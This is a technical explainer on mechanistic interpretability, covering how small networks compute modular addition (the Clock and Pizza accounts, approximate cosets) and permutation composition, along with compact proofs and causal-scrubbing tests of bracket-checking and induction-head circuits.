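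The network with constant attention still reached 100% accuracy. In the account that Zhong and colleagues gave, the attention layer averages the positions of a and b on the circle, which gives the midpoint between them. By a standard identity, that midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The midpoint's direction is half the angle of the sum, or the opposite direction if the factor in front is negative. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions nearest to these lines look like pizza slices. The MLP layer then doubles the angle. This also removes the ambiguity, because opposite directions differ by 180° and their doubles differ by a full turn. ReLU neurons can double the angle approximately because they can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

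The midpoint's distance from the centre carries over into the answer, so the two algorithms produce different logits for each frequency:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, and the same is true of 2 and 8. A network that uses only the midpoint therefore can't distinguish the two pairs' sums, 8 and 10.

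### How other frequencies fill the gap

With a prime modulus such as 59, no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some come very close. The main circles in the constant-attention network had frequencies 3, 17 and 44. One example is the sum 20 + 22 = 42, assuming that the three frequencies have equal weight.

| | Frequency 3 | Frequency 17 | Frequency 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
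| Angle between 20 and 22 on the circle | 37° | 153° | 177° | |
| Pizza factor for this pair | 0.949 | 0.237 | 0.027 | |
| Score for 42, the right answer | 0.949 | 0.237 | 0.027 | 1.213 |
| Score for 43 | 0.901 | −0.056 | −0.001 | 0.844 |
| Score for 21 | 0.865 | 0.225 | −0.014 | 1.076 |

Frequency 44 gives almost no signal because 20 and 22 are nearly opposite on its circle. Frequency 3 gives a strong signal but scores 42 and 43 almost the same. Frequency 17 separates those two. The correct answer, 42, gets the highest total score, but only 0.14 more than 21, which comes second. Under the Clock formula, 42 would score 3 and 21 would score 1.33.

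Zhong and colleagues found this pattern when they kept only one circle in the embeddings. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain values of a−b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The standard-attention network got every sum right with three circles, and with one, its accuracy did not depend on a−b.

### Two measurements that separate them

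They based two measurements on these differences. One of them, distance irrelevance, compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs (a, b) with the same a−b to how much it varies across all pairs. It is near 0 if a−b determines the logit, as in the Pizza, and near 1 if the logit doesn't depend on a−b.

Gradient symmetry measures whether a small change to the embedding of a affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the embedding of b. If a network adds x and y, a small change to either has the same effect, but if it multiplies them, the effects generally differ because the effect of changing x depends on y.

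| | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |

Almost all of the symmetry in the constant-attention network comes from its design, because its MLP layer receives little more than a sum of the two embeddings. The symmetry therefore shows that this network can't multiply in its attention layer, but not that training led to the Pizza algorithm rather than the Clock.

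To see where the change happens, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks that mixed standard and constant attention in different proportions. As the share of standard attention rose, the networks moved from Pizza-like to Clock-like values, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. The team attributes this to extra width helping the MLP layer more than it helps attention, but they didn't test this separately.

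The boundary applies only to networks whose embeddings form clean circles. These were 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity and cites their paper as part of its evidence. Part of this discrepancy may come from Zhong and colleagues' strict threshold for a circle, which a network could miss if it mixed several frequencies in the same directions.

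Comparing how well the two formulas fit the logits is a weak test of which one is right, because their predictions overlap heavily. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) built artificial logits from each formula and found that each explained 81% of the variance of the other. This figure follows from the extra |cos| factor in one of the formulas. Over a full turn, |cos| averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so a formula without the factor captures (2/π)² ÷ 1/2, or 0.81, of the variance.

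A Pizza network would also have passed the most impressive ablation in the 2023 work on the Clock. Keeping only the parts of its logits that depend on a+b would replace the factor that varies with a−b with its average, 2/π. The weak pairs would then get as strong a signal as the rest, and the loss would probably fall, as it did for Nanda and Chan's team.

### The MLP layer as numerical integration

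Zhong and colleagues had checked that the MLP layer doubles the angle by running the layer on every input and recording the results. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the neurons double the angle in networks with constant attention.

Each neuron is most active when the midpoint lies in a certain direction, and its output weights favour answers at twice that angle. Suppose the midpoint lies at 30°. The neurons that prefer 30° are the most active, and they raise answers near 60°. Those that prefer 0° and 60° are slightly less active and raise answers near 0° and 120°, and these two effects average out to 60°. If there are enough neurons and their preferred directions are spread evenly, the total approximates an integral:

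∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs over a full turn. Numerical integration estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, and here each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its activity and output angle set the height, and the size of its weights sets the width.

In their main network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3–5%. They also used the explanation to derive a limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. That limit was much looser, at 48–70%, but holds for all inputs. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input as in its output. They calculated errors only for these 100. For 82% of the combinations of network and frequency, all the errors were below 10%. The explanation therefore describes many of the networks well, but this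 check left out about a third of them.

They also found something that the Pizza account had not led them to expect. The Clock formula fitted the logits of their main network better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 (1 is a perfect fit). Yet this network had constant attention and could not multiply in its attention layer. Most neurons also responded weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This adds a term proportional to

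−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is at its most positive when a and b are opposite each other, where the Pizza signal vanishes. The two terms together depend much less on a−b than the Pizza term alone. Zhong and colleagues had found circles with the same formula in their own network and called them accompanying pizzas, but there they contributed little to the final answer.

A network that averages positions can reach a 98% fit to the Clock's logits, so logits that look like the Clock's don't show that a network works like the Clock. This also weakens the evidence from the 95% fit in the original work.

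### Narrowing down the answer by approximate remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more general algorithm. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders after division by those numbers determine the answer. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so a number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10.

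An early hypothesis was that networks would use the Chinese remainder theorem whenever the modulus could be split into coprime factors. Early results seemed to support this, because the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. But they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that did not divide the modulus, and the neurons for both kinds behaved in much the same way. The theorem also can't help with a prime modulus such as 59, and networks learn addition with a prime modulus just as well.

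The team therefore loosened the idea of a remainder. On the circle with frequency 17 and modulus 59, the nearest neighbours of 42 are 35 and 49, because numbers that differ by 7 lie next to each other. A neuron with this frequency is active for a run of neighbours such as 28, 35, 42, 49 and 56. The team calls such a set an approximate coset, since an exact coset contains all the numbers with the same remainder. On the circle with frequency 3, the neighbours of 42 are 22 and 3, and with frequency 44 they are 38 and 46. Only 42 is at the centre of all three runs. The network can find the answer where the sets overlap, much as several overlapping rules picked out 85 in the arithmetic example.

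McCracken and colleagues proved that if the frequencies are random and the logits are a sum of Clock cosines, the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to have a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a 90% chance that the right answer leads by at least a tenth of its own score, their formula gives 5 frequencies for a modulus of 59, 6 for 113 and 7 for 1,000. Raising the required lead to half the score increases the number for a modulus of 59 from 5 to 14.

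They then trained networks over a wide range of moduli, both prime and composite, and counted the frequencies. In transformers with constant or standard attention and in networks made only of MLP layers, the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve. In the first layer, almost every neuron's input was a sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. Nanda and colleagues had described most neurons with formulas that include products of the two waves. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' activity after ReLU, which itself creates products from a sum, and their formulas also allowed plain sums.

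### One family of shapes

*The Clock and the Pizza* distinguishes the two algorithms by what the attention layer passes to the MLP layer. In the Clock it is a point on a circle at the angle w(a+b), and in the Pizza it is the midpoint between the points for a and b, which can lie anywhere in a disc. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) checked this difference directly by analyzing all the neurons of one frequency together.

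They assumed that each neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b. Each wave's phase determines the number at which it peaks. If the two phases are always equal, the neurons together can represent only two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which form the Pizza's disc. If the phases vary independently, the neurons represent all four quantities separately, and the possible inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. Adding the torus's coordinates in pairs gives the disc. Neither case produces the Clock's circle.

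The team then downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the inputs to the neurons of a given frequency, and those inputs formed the same disc. This is good evidence against the Clock explanation, which predicted a circle even though its own published example formed a disc. In an MLP network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, the inputs formed a torus.

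They repeated the comparison on 703 networks of each of four designs, recording the pair (a, b) that made each neuron most active. With standard or constant attention, these pairs clustered around a = b, as expected if the phases are nearly equal. The two attention designs were less than 0.04 apart on a measure of the difference between two distributions, and each was at least 0.17 from the side-by-side design. The difference between the two attention designs was small but statistically significant.

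Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice", and that the two designs are very close under all the metrics they tried. The second claim is too strong for their own results. In their recalculation, neither of the older measurements always distinguished the designs, but on gradient symmetry the designs were 0.78 apart, and the largest distance between any two designs was 1.35. They also report that, with standard attention, some neurons receive a small wave in a+b in addition to the separate waves. Attention therefore does some of the multiplying that the Clock requires, though too little to be the main method.

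### What is left of the Clock?

The Clock does not describe how networks with constant attention work, since those networks average the two positions. Nanda and Chan's team had studied only networks with standard attention, so this result showed that their account does not cover every network that learns modular addition, but it did not contradict what they found in their own network.

For networks with standard attention, whether the Clock explanation is right depends on which version is meant. In the original account, the network places numbers on circles, the MLP activations contain the cosine and sine of w(a+b), and the logits follow cos(w(a+b−c)). These claims have held up, but they left the step in between mostly unexplained, and the integration account explains it at a lower level of description. The more specific version in *The Clock and the Pizza*, in which attention has already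 added the angles before the MLP layer, is probably false for most such networks. However, the geometry paper tested networks with a modulus of 59 and didn't analyze the original network with a modulus of 113, in which two of the four attention heads seemed to compute products.

Recent work on other designs shows why the Clock formula keeps reappearing. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can do modular addition if each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, with independent random phases, and its output phase is the sum of those two phases. With enough neurons, the answer is almost certainly right. The average over neurons depends only on a+b−c, because shifting a or b only shifts phases that were already random. Such a network has the Clock's logits and the torus's neurons, and it never multiplies the wave in a by the wave in b.

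In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained with a modulus of 31 had a distance irrelevance of 0.976–0.990, and adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula improved the fit by at most about 0.1 percentage points. These networks clearly produce Clock logits, but given the proof, that doesn't show how they compute them.

### Does the unifying account predict anything new?

The logarithmic growth in frequencies is a new prediction, and it held when tested over a wide range of moduli. But the proof starts from the Clock's logits and random frequencies, so anyone who accepted the Clock could have derived the prediction too. The growth is therefore not evidence for approximate remainders over the Clock.

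Evidence more specific to remainders comes from a modulus of 66, where networks of every design preferred frequencies that divide 66. A neuron with frequency 11, for example, responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. The Clock account does not explain this preference. However, the team had noticed it in early experiments and built the theory partly to explain it, so the theory did not predict it. The base-15 networks of Fu and colleagues fit the same pattern, with features for remainders after division by 3 and 5.

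A network that relied on neurons without a wave pattern would also contradict the account, as would one whose number of frequencies grew in proportion to the modulus. McCracken and colleagues point out an example of the second kind, an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings. It uses nearly all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduces the number used to a handful, and the researchers say they don't know why.

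The unifying account also loses information. The Pizza formula predicts which sums a network will get wrong if someone removes some of its circles, because the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| identifies the weak pairs. The general algorithm requires only that neurons respond to approximate remainders, so it doesn't determine whether there are weak pairs. Understanding how a particular network fails still requires knowing whether its neurons form a disc or a torus, and what its second frequencies do.

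The same paper conjectures that approximate remainders will explain networks trained on other group operations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had already applied the methods of the Clock work to such operations, including permutations, but another team later disputed its account of permutations. For modular multiplication, some researchers had concluded that networks use nearly all frequencies and therefore follow a different, less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabels each number by an exponent. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of a power of 3. For example, 3² leaves remainder 2 and 3³ leaves remainder 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents 2 and 3, and 3⁵ leaves remainder 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. After this relabelling, the analysis showed that the network uses only a few frequencies and adds angles on circles. The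 earlier analyses had found nearly all frequencies because they arranged the numbers by size instead of by exponent.

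## How did two teams read different algorithms from the same permutation network?

In 2023 and 2024, two teams trained networks of the same design to combine permutations and published different accounts of the algorithm the networks learned. Later work found that both teams had described real properties of single neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together.

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of items, and five items have 120 permutations. Doing one permutation and then another has the same effect as some single permutation, and finding that permutation is called composing the two. Suppose a swaps the items in places 1 and 2, and b swaps those in places 2 and 5. Doing a and then b, written ab, moves item 1 to place 2 and then to place 5, item 2 to place 1, and item 5 to place 2. Doing b and then a would leave item 1 in place 2, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

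The network receives a and b as arbitrary tokens and has to choose ab from 120 possible answers. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends only on a to a number that depends only on b, applies ReLU to the sum, and then raises or lowers the answers' logits. Networks trained on this task grok, as networks trained on modular addition do.

### Matrices that multiply the way permutations compose

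We can write a permutation as a 5×5 matrix of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i and column j if item i goes to place j. Multiplying the matrix of a by the matrix of b gives the matrix of ab. Any assignment of matrices to permutations with this property is called a representation, which is a different sense of the word from a network's representation of numbers.

The 5×5 matrices all leave a list of five equal numbers unchanged, so they are partly redundant. Removing this redundancy leaves 4×4 matrices, called the standard representation. The sign representation is even smaller, a single number that is +1 if an even number of swaps produces the permutation and −1 if an odd number does. The permutations of five items have seven representations that don't split into smaller ones.

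*A Toy Model of Universality*, by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, proposed that the network looks up the matrices of a and b, multiplies them, and gives each answer c the score

trace[ρ(a) × ρ(b) × ρ(c⁻¹)],

where ρ(a) is the matrix of a, c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For a 5×5 matrix, the trace counts the items that the permutation leaves in place. If c = ab, then undoing c after ab puts every item back, and the trace is 5. Any other answer misplaces at least two items, so its trace is at most 3. The 4×4 matrices give the same numbers minus 1. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

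The team supported the proposal with four kinds of evidence from its main network. A weighted sum of the traces for the standard representation and the sign explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits, and keeping only that part lowered the loss by 70%. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible directions, which matches the 16 entries of the standard representation's 4×4 matrix plus one for the sign. The team could recover the standard matrix of ab almost exactly from the neurons' activity. Removing the directions that hold this matrix raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than random guessing, while removing the directions for a alone or b alone did not change it. The team found similar results for seven groups of permutations or numbers, in transformers as well as in networks like this one.

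The multiplication step had the least support. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons could multiply in only one case, the sign, which is a single number. In the neurons for the standard representation, 11.3% of the variance in activity lay in the directions for the matrix of ab, and 76.7% lay in the directions for a alone and b alone.

### A histogram with a few spikes

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reproduced the setup, training 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. At first, they also saw the networks' activations concentrate on a few representations. A histogram of one neuron's input before ReLU changed their view. The part that depends on the input permutation a could have taken 120 values, one for each permutation, but it took only a few, and permutations with the same value belonged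 to the same coset.

The 24 permutations that leave item 1 in place form a subgroup, because doing one of them after another gives another of the 24. The 24 permutations that send item 1 to place 2 form a coset of this subgroup, as do those that send it to place 3, 4 or 5. Together, the subgroup and these four cosets contain each of the 120 permutations exactly once. Sorting permutations by which item they send to place 5 also gives five sets of 24. The neuron in the histogram followed the cosets of a different subgroup, which has 20 members and so divides the 120 permutations into six sets.

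The team then compared every neuron with all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five items, or all 1,455 for six items. They calculated the ratio of the variation in a neuron's values within a subgroup's cosets to the variation overall. A ratio below 1 means that sorting the values by coset reduces their variation. More than 99.2% of neurons had a ratio below 1, and the vast majority had one below a millionth. In 126 of the 128 five-item networks, removing all the neurons that failed this test left the accuracy unchanged.

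### One neuron and its 25 cases

Stander and colleagues describe an example neuron that helps determine whether ab sends item 1 to place 5. Its input is the sum of two numbers from this table.

| Place | Added if a sends item 1 to this place | Added if b moves the item in this place to place 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

For the a and b from the beginning of this section, a sends item 1 to place 2, which adds 2, and b moves the item in place 2 to place 5, which adds −2. The sum is 0, and ab sends item 1 to place 5. The two numbers cancel exactly when a sends item 1 to the place whose item b moves to place 5.

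The rows for a and b combine in 25 equally common ways. Five give a sum of 0, ten give a positive sum, and ten give a negative sum. ReLU turns the negative sums into 0, so the neuron is active in only the ten positive cases. Item 1 never ends up in place 5 when the neuron is active, and ends up there only a third of the time when it is inactive. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active in the ten negative cases, so both neurons are inactive only when ab sends item 1 to place 5.

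A network can find the answer without multiplying any matrices by using 25 such detectors, one for each pair of item and place. When a detector is active, it raises the logits of all the answers that don't send its item to its place. Every active detector therefore raises the right answer's logit. A wrong answer sends at least two items to the wrong places, so at least two active detectors don't raise its logit.

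### Why the first team's evidence also fitted cosets

Suppose we count how many of the 25 cosets ("sends item 1 to place 1", "sends item 1 to place 2" and so on) contain both ab and c. This is the number of items that ab and c send to the same place. It is also the number of items that stay in place if we do ab and then undo c, which is the trace of that combined permutation's 5×5 matrix. In this case, the coset count and the trace therefore predict the same logits up to a constant. Stander and colleagues proved more generally that the coset count correlates with the trace, so the 84.8% fit doesn't show which of the two algorithms the network uses.

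The embeddings also fit both accounts. The example neuron's value for a (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) is a weighted sum of the entries in the first row of a's 5×5 matrix. Because the five values add up to zero, the redundant part of the matrix drops out and only the 4×4 standard representation remains. A network made entirely of such neurons would have embeddings that use the 16 directions of the standard representation, even though it never looks up a matrix to multiply. A set of coset detectors would also contain the matrix of ab, since its entries record which item goes to which place. Under both accounts, removing these directions would ruin the network.

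The matrix account didn't predict the histogram, because a neuron that reads an arbitrary mixture of the 16 entries would generally take many different values across the 120 permutations, rather than one per coset. Stander and colleagues also found that the effects of neurons on the logits had an average correlation of 0.81 when the neurons were for the same coset, but about zero when their subgroups were merely related, such as those that fix item 1 and those that fix item 2. These related neurons often use the same representation, so cosets, rather than representations, seem to be the network's units. The two accounts coincide only for the sign, because the even and odd permutations form two cosets and multiplying the signs of a and b gives the sign of ab.

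### Causal tests that a network without cosets also passed

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account's predictions by changing the networks. Swapping the embeddings of a and b should ruin performance, because the two embeddings sort permutations into different kinds of coset. Reversing the sign of both embeddings should do no harm, because numbers that cancelled still cancel, but reversing only one should ruin performance. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron then also detects negative sums. Noise that pushes the neurons' inputs upwards should hurt more than noise that pushes them downwards, because many inputs are exactly zero.

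All the predictions held. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then ran the same tests on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups are zero by itself and the whole set, so exact cosets can't explain how these networks work. The approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues propose for all such networks could still explain them.

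| Change | Accuracy, permutations of five items | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both sides | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one side | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The changes affected both kinds of network in the same direction. The tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is weak evidence for it, because networks without exact cosets pass too. Stander and colleagues had counted the improvement from the absolute value as evidence specifically against the matrix account, but that argument no longer works.

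### How the neurons combine

Both accounts are also incomplete. The matrix account doesn't explain how the ReLU neurons multiply. The coset account explains when a neuron's input is zero but doesn't determine its other values, and many choices of those values would give a network that performs badly. It also doesn't specify the exact output weights or include the constant that the network adds to each logit.

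Wu and colleagues found that the matrices of a representation shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For the standard representation there are five of these vectors, one per item, evenly spaced in four dimensions. The network has a neuron, or a group of neurons acting as one, for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, and all 25 use the same direction to turn vectors into numbers. In terms of items and places, this direction is a list of five numbers v₁ to v₅ that add up to zero. Up to a constant, the formula for the standard representation then reduces to

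score(c) = −Σ ReLU(v[a(i)] − v[b⁻¹(c(i))]),

where the sum runs over the five items. Here a(i) is the place to which a sends item i, c(i) is the place to which the proposed answer sends it, and b⁻¹(c(i)) is the place from which b would fill c(i). With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron for item 1 and place 5 is the example neuron above.

If c is the right answer, a moves each item to the place b takes it from, so each term subtracts a number from itself and the score is 0. Any other answer gets a penalty, provided the five numbers are all different. The table shows this for the a and b from the beginning of this section.

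| Answer: places of items 1 to 5 | Penalty from item 1 | Penalty from item 2 | Penalty from items 3 to 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 3, 4, 2 (right) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 5, 3, 4, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | −8 |

Changing a and b reassigns the same 120 scores to different answers, so the right answer leads by the same margin in all 14,400 questions. This requires all the neurons to share the same five numbers, a relationship between neurons that neither earlier account included.

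The formula also explains why the absolute value helped. The five differences inside the ReLUs always add up to zero, so the total penalty is half the sum of their absolute values. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles that total, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

This account also explains a result that puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. They had expected networks to prefer representations with small matrices, but the standard representation turned up much more often than another one that also has 4×4 matrices. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices shuffle has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors, so the standard representation needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100. Across all the representations, the size of this smallest set matches the order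 of popularity, while the size of the matrices doesn't. The popularity figures were already public, so the match wasn't predicted in advance.

Wu and colleagues treat the earlier observations as correct. They proved that if the part of a neuron's input that depends on a follows a single representation and is constant on cosets, it must have the form their account describes. The same holds for b. Each earlier team had therefore observed one of the two properties that together determine a neuron's input from each permutation.

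### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

To compare explanations, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is on a finite task is to run it on every input. If we understand the network, we should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with less computation. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy. The program assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so a false explanation produces a weak bound, but the bound still holds.

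Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. The table compares three kinds of proof, using averages over all the networks.

| What the proof relies on | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
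| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation, in its best version | 2 million | 70.2% |

Proofs based on more understanding were shorter but gave weaker guarantees, because the explanation leaves out small effects that the program has to treat as harmful. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. The worst-case assumption can also be far too pessimistic. When the team simplified several matrices at once, each error was small, but the program had to treat the errors as reinforcing one another, which made the guarantee worthless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a comparison of ways to judge interpretability research, values compact proofs because they assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

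For the permutation networks, Wu and colleagues' program first builds an idealized network that follows their formula exactly. In this network, the correct answer leads by the same amount on every question, so one run is enough to measure the lead. The program then calculates, for each question, how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. If that distance is smaller than the lead, the real network must be right.

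They trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to try every input. For 45% of the networks, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The time saved has no practical use here, and the 0.75 seconds excludes the time spent finding the explanation for each network. But the speedup shows that the explanation compresses the computation, and it grows with the number of permutations.

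A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network, even after the researchers retrained the networks without the added constant that this account leaves out. They didn't build a program from the matrix account, which does not explain the ReLU step. They caution that a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, because some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

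### The networks that the new account doesn't explain

The guarantees clustered near 100% and at 0%. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, 55 fitted their account, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. The other 45, which are not the 45 with strong guarantees, deviated from it in at least one of two ways. Some had neurons that did not share the same five numbers. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, so training may have stopped at a poorer solution. Some lacked neurons for some of the pairs. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular-addition networks approximate an integral.

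All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had found in single neurons. Those properties are therefore compatible with more than one way of combining the neurons, including at least one that nobody has described. The unexplained share was 48% for permutations of four items and 78% for the 60 even permutations of five items. These shares may also depend on the training method. Wu and colleagues used a different optimizer variant from the earlier teams and trained for a tenth as long as Stander and colleagues did, though they noticed no significant differences in the resulting networks.

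## How did incomplete or wrong accounts pass their tests?

The coset account passed a series of causal tests, but networks without exact cosets passed them too. Other tests were weak in different ways. A nonlinear probe can compute the answer itself, as the Othello probes may have done. The positional account of retrieval did well on lists of two or three groups but badly on longer ones. Accounts of how networks check brackets, continue repeated text and pick the right name in a sentence also did well until stricter tests showed how much each one left out.

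### Resampling whatever shouldn't matter

A hypothesis about what matters inside a network is also a hypothesis about what doesn't. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organization published in 2022, turns this into a test with four steps:

1. Researchers write down which parts of the network matter and which feature of the input each part responds to.
2. They rewrite the network as a tree, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. As long as all the copies are the same, the output doesn't change.
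3. They pick a reference input. For each part that matters, they swap in activations from a random input that shares the relevant feature with the reference. For every other part, they swap in activations from any random input.
4. They measure how well the network still predicts the right answer for the reference input, and repeat this with many references.

The interchange interventions on the adding network changed a variable and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. Causal scrubbing changes everything except the variables in the hypothesis and checks that the answer stays the same, since performance should hardly change if the hypothesis is right. *Causal Abstraction* fits both methods into one theory.

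The swaps are a strict test because they also affect the parts that matter. If an attention head responds only to whether a sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, any two sequences with equal numbers must be interchangeable at that head, however else they differ.

### A bracket checker that scored 88%

The Redwood researchers tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has its own closing bracket later. From an earlier analysis, they thought the network ran two tests. The count test checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The horizon test checks that no stretch running to the end of the sequence has more opening than closing brackets. In their account, two attention heads carry the result of the count test and a third carries the result of the horizon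 test.

For example, the reference input could be "())(". It has two brackets of each kind, so it passes the count test, but it fails the horizon test because nothing closes the last bracket. The two counting heads could get activations from "()()", which also passes the count test, and the horizon head from "(((", which also fails the horizon test. The rest of the network could get its activations from any sequence. If the account is right, the network should still output "unbalanced".

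The researchers expressed the result as the share of loss recovered. This is 100% if the scrubbed network's loss matches the original's, and 0% if it matches the loss they get by shuffling the network's answers among the sequences.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads carry the count test and one the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
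| The counting heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with details of what all three heads read | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled answers) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The hypothesis that scored 88% was wrong about sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but start with a closing one. These sequences pass the count test, but the counting heads already treat them as unbalanced. The researchers note that nobody could have guessed this from the score. The mistake lowered the score only a little because the feature named in the hypothesis usually agrees with the one the heads respond to.

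The percentages also make the hypotheses look better than they are. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always reported a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573. That would count as recovering 87% of the loss, almost as much as the first hypothesis and more than the detailed one. The Redwood researchers acknowledged that their detailed hypothesis did worse than a constant guess, but they still considered it meaningful, partly because the network is very confident and confident mistakes raise the loss far more than cautious ones.

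Small differences in recovered loss can matter a lot. In the detailed account, the counting heads get their information from one head in the first layer. The network recovered 88% of the loss when the researchers gave the counting heads that head's output from sequences with the same count-test result, and 84% when the output came from random sequences.

A score can also rise for the wrong reason. In a test of what the horizon head reads, the researchers raised the score from 77% to 81% by declaring one attention layer's contribution irrelevant. They judged the improvement unjustified and concluded that a hypothesis also needs testing by people who are trying to disprove it.

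### What an induction head reads

In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the same team tested the circuit that continues repeated sequences, such as A B C A B, in a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. The second-layer heads that continue the sequence are called induction heads.

An attention head compares a query at the current position with a key at each earlier position, attends to the positions where they match, and copies their values. The team's first hypothesis was close to Olsson and colleagues' 2022 account. Under this hypothesis, the query comes only from the current token, the key only from a first-layer head that copies the previous token, and the value only from the token at the attended position. In A B C A B, the query at the second B therefore matches the key at C.

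The researchers used text ending in tokens after which repetition is especially informative. Running the induction heads on unrelated text raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and they measured how much of this difference each hypothesis recovered. They scrubbed the query, key and value separately, then all three together.

| What the induction heads read, according to the hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
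|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source each, as in the original account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, each with its average attention to the current token (and, for keys, the previous one) | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
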